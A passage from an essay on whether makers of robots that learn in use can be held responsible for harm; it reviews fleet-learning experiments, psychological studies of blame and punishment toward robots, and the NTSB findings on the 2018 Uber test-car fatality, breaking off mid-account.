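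Guarantees of this kind have their own assumptions, which concern engineering more than learning. The robot must not be able to alter the limiting program as it learns, and every command from the policy to the motors must pass through that program. The motors must also carry out their commands. A robot dog that falls down the stairs will exceed half a metre per second whatever commands its motors receive. Somebody also has to choose a limit low enough for the people nearby, which depends on what children's bones can withstand. But engineers can test the motors and the short limiting program before the robot is sold, and those parts stay the same afterwards.

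More useful limits usually need more assumptions. A fixed speed limit makes the dog slow even in an empty room, so a designer might prefer to let it run unless somebody is close. If the dog takes a tenth of a second to react and then slows by two metres per second every second, it needs 48 centimetres to stop from 1.2 metres per second, so it could safely go that fast with a child half a metre away. This is only true if the child stands still and the dog has noticed her. The dog may well use a trained network to notice people, in which case the guarantee is no better than the network's error rate. Santoro and colleagues observe that the rule for what they call an unsociable robot is easy to state, but that the available methods of carrying it out become much less reliable as the robot's surroundings get more cluttered, and few robots work anywhere more cluttered than a family's living room.

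Even if Matthias's premise about prediction is largely true, people may still have sufficient control over the robot where a fixed limit can contain the harm.

A robot can also cause harm while moving slowly and gently. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* quotes the researcher George Pappas, who points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The two movements can have the same speed and force. The robot that unplugs the refrigerator with the insulin in it can also do so slowly and gently. A manufacturer could forbid its robots to touch plugs, and the guarantee would be as firm as the speed limit if the robots could reliably recognise a plug. But someone would first have to foresee that unplugging things could be dangerous.

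## Tests of robots that learn while they work

A speed limit stays in force whatever a robot learns, but we need experiments to find out how much the robot's behaviour will change. The results bear on Matthias's weaker claim, that it will typically be impossible to predict or control how a machine's surroundings influence it. A robot's manual will still be roughly right after a year if learning mostly makes the robot better at the job people gave it, but it will soon be useless if learning regularly produces new kinds of behaviour, like the robot dog's gallop.

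Engineers who wanted more reliable robots ran most of the recent experiments. Their robots practised jobs such as folding shirts and packing phones while people watched, and usually improved within hours or days. But in some of the same experiments, learning made the robots much worse.

### People who correct the robot

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, had a robot arm fit gears onto a board and pack coffee pods. A person watched and took over with a hand controller whenever the robot seemed about to fail. The arm started with a policy trained on a few demonstrations. After each round of work, the researchers trained a new policy on the recordings, giving extra weight to the person's corrections and no weight to the robot's actions just before them. Over three rounds, the robot succeeded more often without help, and the person took over less. With the person's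 help, it completed every task.

Liu and colleagues ignored the moments before each takeover because people are slow to react. Their operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot carried out about 15 actions in that time. A robot dog moving at half a metre per second would cover a metre in two seconds. Parents whose manual tells them to supervise the dog therefore have less control than it seems, since they would have to start reacting while the dog was still more than a metre from the child.

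The robotics company Physical Intelligence has combined corrections with the robot's own trial and error. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of robot arms to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure. A second neural network learned from these labels to estimate how far the robot was from finishing, and the researchers used its estimates to mark the actions that had helped. They then trained the policy on all the actions, with the marks attached, so that they could later have it produce only helpful ones.

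For the boxes, the researchers collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. For T-shirts and shorts, they used 300 attempts per round and no corrections. On the hardest jobs, espresso and mixed laundry, practice roughly halved the failures and more than doubled successes per hour. The final policies succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on everything except mixed laundry, and one made espresso for 13 hours without a break. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

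Amin and colleagues also used practice to remove one particular fault. Their robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They counted this as a failure and let the robot practise for two rounds of 600 attempts each, after which it folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time. They did not have to read what the neural network had learned to correct it, although Matthias thought that people lose control of such networks partly because they cannot read them. They did have to notice the fault and collect 1,200 attempts, which is easy enough for a misplaced collar but would be unacceptable if each failure hurt someone.

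### Fleets that share a policy

A company with many robots can pool their experience. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the robot maker AGIBOT, used 16 of the company's two-armed robots. The robots restocked grocery shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes. A central computer collected their recordings, improved a single policy by reinforcement learning and sent it back to all of them. People took over when they thought a robot needed correcting. The experiment lasted four hours and produced about 60 hours of robot experience.

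A policy trained only on demonstrations scored an average of 0.76 over eight tasks. Training on stored recordings of earlier attempts raised the average to 0.88, and learning in use then raised it to 0.95, so most of the gain came before the robots began to learn on the job. Learning in use helped most with the long tasks, such as making tea, where the score rose from 0.72 to 0.89. For these tasks the evaluators gave half marks for a step that the robot completed with a small flaw or on a second try, so 0.89 is not the share of faultless attempts.

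*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with up to 96 AgiBot robots. In the hardest task, a robot had to put a phone, its case, a manual, a cable and a charger into a box and close the lid. The researchers first trained a policy on demonstrations and corrections. After that, nobody corrected the robots, and operators only labelled each attempt, reset the table and watched for danger. When an attempt failed, a computer compared the last few seconds before the failure with the successful attempts to find similar moments. It then trained the policy more heavily on what the robots had done at those moments in the successful attempts.

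In one working day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. The researchers tested the result on two robots that had contributed no data, with 60 trials each. Success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. People who operated the same kind of robot by remote control succeeded 75 per cent of the time.

In these experiments, the robots changed how they did a task much more than what they were trying to do. A robot that imitates its own successes gets better at closing the box, while still putting the phone inside. A family that owned such a robot would see fewer failures, and the original manual would still apply.

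However, the labels record only whether the robot did the job. If an arm brushed somebody's hand on its way to the lid and then closed the box, an operator following the rules for phone packing could label the attempt a success, and the training would make that movement more likely. Someone has to decide beforehand that touching a hand counts as a failure. The researchers made a similar rule for another task, assembling a stool, where the robot failed if it poked the table.

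### When learning makes a robot worse

In the same experiment, the researchers varied the number of robots learning together and gave each robot the same amount of time to collect experience. The table gives the share of successful trials before and after this stage of learning for the smallest and largest fleets.

| Task | Before | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
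| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

In every task, learning with the smallest fleet left the policy worse than before. The drop was only two or three trials in 120 for flowers and clothes, which could be chance, but it was 34 trials for packing a phone. The researchers suggest that a few robots may not collect enough varied successes to learn from. Every robot had the same amount of time, so small fleets also had less data, and we cannot tell whether a few robots would catch up with more practice. A robot learning alone would need 96 days to practise as much as the largest fleet did in one day.

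A steeper fall occurred at an earlier stage, when the robots were still learning from human corrections. After training with a single robot, the policy's success rate fell from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent at assembling the stool and from 15.8 to 0.8 per cent at charging a phone, but rose from 35.8 to 85.8 per cent at arranging flowers. The trials used two other robots, and the researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to the first robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. It may have performed much better on the robot used for training.

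If that explanation is right, accidents will be harder to investigate. Suppose a family's robot has learned at home for a year and then hurts someone. The maker could copy its policy onto a laboratory robot and observe it, but that robot may behave quite differently because the policy has adapted to the original robot and the family's kitchen.

Learning with one robot does not always go so badly. The researchers also took the better policy from the table's "before" column, froze it, and let a single robot learn a correction to its movements, limiting how far the correction could depart from the original. People intervened in 20 to 80 per cent of the practice, depending on the task. Success rose from 60.0 to 75.8 per cent at charging a phone and from 79.2 to 85.0 per cent at packing one, and no task got worse by more than 3.3 percentage points. The method differed from the others in several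 ways, so the limit may not be what made it safer. But the limit would allow a maker to promise that each command from a robot learning alone will stay close to what the tested policy would have done, although small departures can still add up over a minute of movement.

The quality of the teaching matters too. When six people packed phones by remote control, the best succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts and the worst in 25 per cent. Amin and colleagues' method treats every human correction as good, an assumption they call reasonable if experts always correct well. Liu and colleagues' method adjusts the training so that corrections make up half of it. In a home, the person correcting the robot could be a tired parent or a seven-year-old who makes it drop things for fun. A maker who uses such a method chooses to trust whoever holds the controls, and so shares responsibility for what that person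 teaches the robot.

### Robots that add skills of their own

In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) let a simulated arm find its own goals among three coloured cubes and two boxes. A user stated a purpose, such as learning to manipulate blue objects, and a language model picked out the relevant objects. The arm started near one of them and earned rewards for finding situations it could not yet predict well, for coming within 15 centimetres of the chosen cube, and for lifting it by 5 centimetres.

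The arm learned to reach for the cube, push it and put it in a box, though nobody had rewarded it specifically for pushing or for using the box. Two comparison methods that explored without a purpose did not begin to learn to put cubes in boxes. The arm with a purpose did somewhat worse with the cube that the user had not mentioned. The user therefore had a form of control over the robot, because one sentence changed which skills it learned.

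The purpose also controls the robot only loosely, because it directs the robot towards an object but leaves open what the robot learns to do with it. If a family told their kitchen robot to learn about drawers, this method would lead it to the drawer with the knives. This gives Matthias some support, since a manufacturer could not have listed in advance every skill the arm would acquire. But the arm did nothing as surprising as a gallop, and it operated in a simulation with five objects.

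In *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks*, Su (2026) proposes a robot that keeps a library of methods. When the robot faces a task, it looks in the library for a suitable method. If it finds none, a language model plans how to learn one, and the robot adds the method to the library once it has worked. The library is part of the robot's policy as defined earlier, because it determines what the robot does.

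Su tested the idea on 20 tasks, each a written instruction with a correct sequence of actions, and repeated every task five times. The robot succeeded every time, while a version that used the language model for every attempt succeeded 95 per cent of the time. The robot's first attempt at a task took 8.8 seconds, compared with 7.6 for the other version, because it had to learn the task. Later attempts took about 6.3 seconds and didn't need the language model. The robot could also store a method after watching somebody else succeed, without trying it first.

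A robot with such a library might become more predictable to the people who live with it, because it would do the same thing each time. But its maker would know less and less about it, unless the robot reported each new method. A robot that learns by watching could also pick up a habit from someone who never meant to teach it, such as a father who opens the oven with his foot. Su's test repeated the same tasks, so it does not show whether the robot would notice that an old method no longer worked well, for instance after the family replaced the oven.

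### Exploration, forgetting and drift

Three kinds of failure matter especially for responsibility, because each could make a robot dangerous even if it was safe when sold.

Exploration is harmful if a robot hurts someone or breaks something while trying out an action. None of the experiments described here measured how often this happens. Amin and colleagues call their robot's exploration "largely greedy", meaning that it mostly did what already seemed best, and new behaviour came from random variation and human corrections. Cartoni and colleagues' arm explored more freely, but it was simulated and could not hurt anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. These results show that robots can improve a great deal with very little exploration, but not that exploration is safe.

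Forgetting is the loss of an old skill while a robot learns a new one. It happens because a neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so changing them for one task can spoil another. Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues (2020) name it as an unsolved problem for robots that learn many tasks in *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots*. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to keep clear of a baby's high chair, and the baby then spends a month away. If the robot goes on learning, it may have lost the habit by the time she returns, but her parents will have good reason to trust it because it kept clear before.

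Wang and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring about forgetting. Their policy kept its perfect scores on two of the shelf tasks while it improved at the tea and cocktail tasks. But the robots continued to practise all eight tasks, and the training included old recordings as well as new ones. To measure forgetting in the high-chair case, researchers would have to stop a robot from practising one skill, train it on others for weeks and then test the first again. None of these experiments did that. Su's library avoids part of the problem because adding a method does not overwrite the old ones.

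Drift is a gradual change away from the behaviour that people tested, either because small updates accumulate or because the surroundings change and the robot adapts to them. To avoid drift, Amin and colleagues found it useful to start again from the original policy in each round and train it on all the data collected so far. This is evidence that engineers take the problem seriously, but they did not publish how far the policy would otherwise have drifted. For a change of surroundings, the nearest thing to a measurement is the single-robot policy that could hardly assemble a stool on other robots, but that policy had stopped learning before the change. A robot that continued to learn might recover, or it might adapt to the new place and do worse when it returned to the old one.

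The experiments showed that a robot's performance can drop severely after learning. Harmful exploration, the loss of skills that a robot no longer practises, and drift over months are also plausible dangers, but their size is unknown.

### Who decides when the policy changes

If each robot changes its own policy, as in Su's proposal, the maker controls little beyond the learning procedure and any fixed limits. It can test how such robots tend to learn, but not the policy that a particular family's robot will later have. If one robot develops a fault, the maker may not hear of it until somebody complains. The maker also cannot easily correct the fault in other robots, because they may have learned something different.

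When the robots only send in recordings and the maker trains a single policy, the maker decides what the robots learn from and when they change. It can leave out recordings of a seven-year-old making the robot drop things, test each new policy before sending it out, keep the old one in case of trouble, and repair a fault in every home at once. Matthias's argument is much weaker for these robots, because the maker chose the policy and could have tested it. A mistake also reaches every home at once, which gives the maker a strong reason to test carefully and makes it easy to identify who should have done so.

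A shared policy may still be untested, however. Wang and colleagues' computer sent a new version to the robots every 50 training steps, too often to run thousands of trials of each version. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, different robots could be running different versions at once. Updating robots this way is sensible in a laboratory, where operators stand by, but in homes it would give up the main advantage of central training.

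Delaying updates for tests may make robots perform worse. With 16 robots packing phones, the researchers got 86.7 per cent success when they sent out a new policy every 500 steps, 80.0 per cent when they sent one every 1,500, and only 75.0 per cent when they sent one every 100. The two lower results fell short of the best by 8 and 14 trials out of 120. It would be hard to argue from such differences that a toy company could not wait a week for tests.

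Robots of the same model also perform differently. During the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs, although all used the same shared policy. Small differences in calibration or table set-up could explain this. A maker that tested an update only on two robots that worked well would have missed the failures, so it needs to test on a representative sample of the robots it has sold, including old ones.

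The experiments used research fleets, so they do not establish whether the robots on sale in 2026 change their policies individually in the home or wait for tested updates from the maker. The claim that a robot "learns from experience" could describe either. Because the maker's control differs greatly between the two, buyers and courts would have to ask which one applies to each model.

### From a working day to years at home

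The experiments were short. Wang and colleagues' robots learned for four hours and the 96-robot fleet for less than eight. Amin and colleagues ran their laundry policy in a new home for just over two hours. A household robot might work for ten years, during which a baby learns to walk, the family moves and a grandparent's eyesight fails. Experiments this short cannot show whether a robot that improves for a day will keep improving for years, stop improving or slowly get worse.

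The tests also include too few trials to rule out rare harms. If none of the 120 trials of the final phone-packing policy had included a dangerous movement, the same calculation as for the robot dog and the dummy would let the researchers claim with 95 per cent confidence only that such movements occur in fewer than 2.5 per cent of jobs. For a household robot that does fifty jobs a day, that would still allow more than one dangerous movement a day on average.

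Robots in a laboratory also have staff to help them. In the 96-robot run, operators decided whether each attempt had succeeded and put everything back in place for the next one. At home, the robot would have to judge its own success or ask the family, who might press "yes" just to stop it asking. Liu and colleagues' robot also needed constant supervision, which few families would provide for a robot they had bought to save time. It was tested with only one operator, whose skill and caution may have affected the results.

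The 96 robots also had 30 equipment faults in one day, from causes such as network failures, bad sensors and computers running out of memory. The researchers had to prevent a robot that restarted after a fault from carrying out a command based on old camera images. They also had to keep such mismatched commands out of the training data, where nobody would have noticed them. A robot learning alone at home would need similar protection. If its camera came loose, it could learn to compensate and then behave strangely once someone fixed the camera.

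*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey on governing AI that acts in the physical world, lists continuous learning and changing surroundings among the problems that existing AI rules need to address differently for machines with bodies. It considers it essential to keep monitoring such machines once they are in use. For robots that learn at home, monitoring could also supply evidence that laboratory tests cannot. If the maker recorded every change to a robot's policy, along with every injury and near miss, it would learn within a few years how often learning makes a robot dangerous, and could no longer claim that it had no way of knowing.

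## Studies of whom people blame when a robot causes harm

Matthias holds that blaming people for something they could not control offends "our sense of justice". This is a moral claim, but "our" makes it partly a claim about what people think, which psychologists can test. If he is right, people should mostly excuse the engineers when they read that a robot dog learned to gallop after it left the factory and that nobody could have foreseen this.

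Few researchers seem to have run that experiment. They have mostly varied who was in charge of a machine, how intelligent it seemed or how much it did by itself. Many were more interested in whether people blame the robot than in whether they excuse its makers.

### A robot that withheld a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Each session ended with a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. Robovie scored the hunt wrongly, so the student did not get the money. Some students accused the robot of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

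In 50-minute interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than a vending machine. Because the study included only 40 students, the true share among similar undergraduates could be between about 50 and 80 per cent.

The students were face to face with the machine that had cost them money, so their anger was probably closer to the resentment Strawson wrote about than a questionnaire rating would be. But losing $20 is not like seeing your child hurt, and it is hard to repeat such a session with hundreds of people. The result also concerns blame for the robot, whereas Matthias's premise concerns blame for people. A student could think both that Robovie had cheated and that its programmers had done a poor job.

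### Stories about robots and the people behind them

In a vignette study, participants read a short story and rate the people and machines in it. Researchers can change only one detail and see whether the ratings change. But the harm is fictional, and participants fill in whatever the story leaves out.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) gave 347 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis knows there is a 20 per cent chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. In one version, Jarvis has no concept of pollution or human health. In another, it has both concepts, can hold a conversation and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking. In the most sophisticated version, it also has something like emotions. Half the participants read that people fell ill,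 and the other half read that nobody did.

Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, which they blamed about equally. They also thought the company more reckless, and its decision more wrong, when it used the simplest robot. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from a company to its robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated. The evidence for this shift is weak, because the difference in blame for the company just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The robot's sophistication accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in blame for the robot, but less than 2 per cent of the variation in blame for the company.

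A simpler explanation is that a company takes a foolish risk when it lets a robot that has no idea what pollution is choose fertilisers. Participants may have blamed the company for that, without moving any blame to or from the robot. If so, they were applying something like the knowledge condition, since they were judging what the company should have known when it chose the robot. Whether anyone fell ill made little difference to most of the ratings, which also suggests that participants were judging the decision to take the risk.

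*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, by Kneer and Markus Christen, bases a vignette on Sparrow's example of an aircraft bombing surrendering soldiers. Its 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read about either a human pilot or an AI pilot "fully capable of taking its own decisions". On average, they rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the middle of a seven-point scale, though the average in Japan was not clearly above it. They held the human pilot considerably more responsible. In all three countries, they held the general who sent the aircraft more responsible when the pilot was a machine.

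This does not refute Matthias, because the story does not say whether the general could have foreseen the bombing. He did not control the human pilot's choice either. Perhaps participants held him less responsible in the version with the human pilot because there was another adult to blame. But they did not excuse him on the grounds that a machine had made the decision.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Awad and colleagues of cars that a person and a computer drive together. In that study, people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers had made a mistake. The paper adds that Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in the situations they tested, so whether automated drivers get more or less blame depends on the comparison. Awad's result doesn't contradict Matthias, who could also blame the human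 driver for her own mistake.

Two accounts of a study of workplace accidents also differ. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) says that the 164 participants usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention to use the Robot?* says that the autonomous robot received more blame than a non-autonomous one, but less than humans did. Both accounts say that people blame a robot more when it acts by itself, but it would be unwise to rely on any stronger claim.

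Average ratings can also hide disagreement about whether it makes sense to blame a machine at all. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people on harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants who thought it could be appropriate to blame machines blamed them as much as they blamed people, and the others chose not to blame them. An average near the middle of the scale may therefore combine two opposite views. Participants disagreed less about the humans, and assigned a lot of blame to both developers and users. If the system gave an openly discriminatory reason for its decision, they blamed the developers and users more, but not the machine.

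### Whether people excuse those who could not have known

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 people that come closer to Matthias's premise. In the story, an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency wrongly gives one of them a low priority, and that patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

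In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to approve every decision, could step in when necessary, or had no say once the system was running. The ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board were much the same in the first two versions but changed markedly when the nurse had no say, and hers changed most. Participants apparently cared whether somebody could have stopped the machine, as Matthias would expect, but not whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only watch for mistakes.

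The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In the good version, the system responded to the considerations the people in charge thought important, and at least one person understood what it could do, where it might fail and what effects it was likely to have. In the bad version, neither was true. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible in the bad version than in the good one, but their ratings of the nurse and of the system stayed about the same.

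People blamed the board more for using a system that nobody understood, although they should have blamed it less if not understanding a machine were always an excuse. Matthias can reply that the hospital could have found out how its system worked, whereas he is concerned with machines that nobody could have predicted. The experiment also changed two things at once, so the lower ratings in the good version may have had nothing to do with anyone's understanding. The differences were small too, accounting for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. Still, the result suggests that people distinguish between ignorance someone could not help and ignorance someone should have done something about.

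Opinion surveys ask more directly who ought to be responsible. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, respondents considered the surgeon most responsible when the surgeon controlled the robot. When the robot had a technical fault, such as failing to carry out a planned operation correctly, they agreed that the manufacturer was most responsible. These answers follow the traditional rule that Matthias summarised, under which the operator is responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. For autonomous robots, respondents still named the surgeon most often, but there was no clear majority.

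Respondents therefore stopped agreeing roughly where Matthias said the traditional rule would fail. But their disagreement about who is responsible does not show that they think nobody is. A survey like this can show which answers are popular, but it is less useful for finding out why, because an autonomous robot differs from a remote-controlled one in many ways. Respondents may have been thinking about who was in the room, who was insured or who had chosen to buy the robot.

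In *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, Noh (2025) pooled the results of existing psychological experiments and found that people treat some AI systems as moral agents even when they do not think the systems have consciousness or free will. People who hold a system responsible also hold its users, programmers and manufacturers responsible, even if they do not think those people did anything wrong.

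If this is also true of robots that learn in use, Matthias was mistaken about our sense of justice. Many people would agree that the engineers of the robot dog had done nothing wrong, but would still hold them partly responsible for the child's injury. However, by "responsible" participants may mean only that the company should explain what happened, or that it should pay. Nguyen and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected larger payments from developers. Someone who thinks only that Sony should pay the hospital bill can still agree with Matthias about blame.

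None of the studies described here compared a robot that had learned to do something harmful with one that people had programmed to do the same thing, so pooling their results cannot provide that comparison either. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested something similar in four countries by varying whether an AI that produced content for someone had been trained on that person's earlier work. Their design is relevant to users who teach their machines, but the training came before the harmful output, and nobody had to deal with a machine that kept changing.

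To test Matthias's claim, researchers could tell the story of the robot dog in four versions. The gallop would be either programmed at the factory or learned in the family's apartment, and the engineers would either have seen similar gaits in their tests or have had no sign of them. Participants would rate how much they blame the engineers and the parents as well as the dog. If Matthias is right about what people think, blame for the engineers should fall steeply when the dog learned the gallop and the engineers had seen no sign of it in their tests. If blame falls just as steeply for a programmed gallop that nobody expected, people care about whether the engineers could foresee the gallop, and learning matters only because it makes the gallop harder to foresee.

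The researchers would also have to ask what participants thought the engineers could have known and done, because participants do not always accept what they read in a story. In their third study, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tried to change how autonomous an AI system seemed to participants, and failed. A participant who reads that nobody could have foreseen a robot dog running into a toddler may not believe it, and would have good reason not to.

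### The wish to punish when there is nobody to punish

In a 2016 paper, before he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome, Danaher described one that worried him, the retribution gap. He argued that when someone is harmed, people want to punish a culprit, and that robots will cause more harm as they spread and become more autonomous. Robots are not fitting targets for punishment, and the people who made and used them may not be either. People will then want to punish somebody when there is nobody it would be right to punish.

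A retribution gap arises when people want someone punished for harm a robot caused, but nobody deserves the punishment. Danaher thinks this could lead people to punish the innocent, and could tempt companies to steer blame towards their machines. If the wish for punishment went unsatisfied too often, people might also lose trust in the law. Experiments can support the psychological claim that people want someone punished, but not the moral claim that nobody deserves it.

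In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,315 US residents how much an agent deserved punishment for causing harm. Each participant read about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war, either under supervision or alone. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, the average rating was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. Participants wanted to punish machines slightly more when the machines had acted alone. A representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

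Many participants wanted to punish machines while doubting that punishment would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, those who had read about machines doubted on average that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89), but thought that the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay compensation.

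Participants who thought a machine could be reformed were no more inclined to punish it than those who did not (a correlation of −0.02), which is evidence against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that participants may have been hoping to reform the machine. Those who expected punishment to deter the machine were more inclined to punish it (0.34). Some people may also say "punish" when they mean that somebody should do something about the machine. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) showed people an online video of a robot admitting its wrongdoing, and titled their paper *People may punish, but not blame robots*. If people can want to punish a robot without blaming it, the wish is not really retributive, because retribution is punishment that somebody deserves.

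These results support part of Danaher's psychological claim, since many people want to punish machines, but they do not show that this wish goes unsatisfied. Participants also thought that the manufacturers and others behind the machines deserved punishment. Lima and colleagues did not test whether punishing a manufacturer would make people less eager to punish its robot, a question that matters a great deal to Danaher's argument and that they propose for future work.

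*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* takes its results as further support for Danaher. Participants assigned about as much total responsibility to the general and the AI pilot as to the general and the human pilot, as we would expect if people look for a certain amount of blame and divide it among whoever is available. However, participants rated responsibility, not punishment, and the two can differ. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish people equally whether they had followed advice from an AI or from a human, but considered them more responsible if the advice came from an AI.

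Nguyen and colleagues examined what happens to a machine's share of the blame once people learn that they cannot blame it. They trained 199 mock jurors to ask questions such as whether a harm was foreseeable. The jurors read about incidents involving generative AI, such as a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

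About 36 per cent of the jurors had assigned some fault to the AI. When these jurors had to reassign that fault, they gave part of it to the victim or the user instead of the company in between 27 and 73 per cent of cases, depending on how the figure is calculated. The stories may have encouraged this by giving the victims some part in what happened. In the kidnapping story, for example, the husband paid without checking that the call was genuine.

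The result supports Danaher's worry that blame may end up on the wrong person. People could shift some of the blame they had first given the robot dog to the injured child's parents, merely because the parents had switched it on. But almost two thirds of the jurors assigned no fault to the AI. People who have learned the tests for legal fault may feel less need to blame a machine in the first place, though Nguyen and colleagues did not compare them with untrained people.

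### From who is blamed to who deserves it

If someone ran the missing experiment and found that most people blamed the robot dog's engineers even for a gallop nobody could have foreseen, that would not show that the engineers deserved the blame.

Participants in a study by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Anyone who treats public opinion about engineers' responsibility as decisive would have to accept this judgment too, but few philosophers would revise their theories of responsibility to match it. If they can reject it, they need a further reason to accept what the public thinks about the car's makers.

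Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, makes a related criticism of Danaher. People's natural desire for retribution does not show that retribution is right. If the desire is a poor guide to what anybody deserves, people might do better to restrain it than to look for someone to punish.

How far the blame people assign can differ from the blame that is deserved depends on a dispute that Oimann and Tollon describe as one about "metaphysical priority". On one view, we should hold a person responsible because she already is responsible, whatever anyone feels about her. Surveys are then at most indirect evidence of who is responsible, as a poll of jurors is indirect evidence about a crime. On the other view, to be responsible is to be someone whom it is fitting to hold responsible, so our practices of blaming help make her responsible. Surveys are more relevant on this view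 because they describe those practices, though a common reaction is still not necessarily a fitting one.

The studies still matter to Matthias's premise because he supports it by appealing to a sense of justice that he assumes his readers share. If they don't share it, he needs another argument. He could argue that most people would excuse a careful driver whose wheel came off without warning, so anyone who excuses her but blames the robot's engineers needs to explain the difference.

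There are two likely explanations, and each challenges a different premise of Matthias's argument. People may think the engineers had more control than Matthias allows, for instance because they could have limited the robot's speed. These people accept that blame requires control but reject his claim that makers lack it. Or people may think that anyone who sells a learning machine is responsible for what it does, whether or not they can control it, and so reject the control condition itself. Kneer and Stuart's results fit the first explanation better, because participants judged the company most harshly when it had most reason to expect trouble. Noh's findings fit the second, unless "responsible" meant only that somebody should explain or pay.

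Even if Matthias were right about what the engineers deserve, people's views would still matter in practice. *In the loop, out of sync* warns that if rules assign responsibility in ways that seem arbitrary, people may see them as unfair and be less willing to comply. A company that told the family of the injured child that nobody was responsible would probably have to show them what it had tried to foresee and what it had done about it. People blamed the hospital board more when nobody understood its system, so the company would be unwise to start by saying it had no idea the robot could do that.

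## How accident inquiries and the law assign responsibility

Matthias wrote in 2004 that the responsibility gap threatens morality as well as "the foundation of the liability concept in law". Since then, investigators, prosecutors, juries and legislators have had to deal with learning machines whose behavior surprised their makers. The most detailed records concern cars that drive themselves at least some of the time.

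### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

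The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and later as a bicycle, changing its classification several times. Uber's engineers had designed it to ignore an object's past positions whenever the classification changed. After each change, it therefore treated her as standing still or travelling along the next lane, although her earlier positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's path.

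With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that Herzberg was in the car's path. It then waited one second before braking, again by design. Uber was worried about false alarms and wanted time for the software to check the danger or for the operator to take over, but the car did not alert the operator during that second. The designers had also not allowed the car to brake hard just to soften a collision that it could not avoid. It hit her at 39 miles per hour. Police determined that the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. By a rough calculation, it needed about 21 metres to stop when it recognised the danger, and it had about 22. Full braking at that moment might just have saved her, and braking slightly late would have made the impact much slower.

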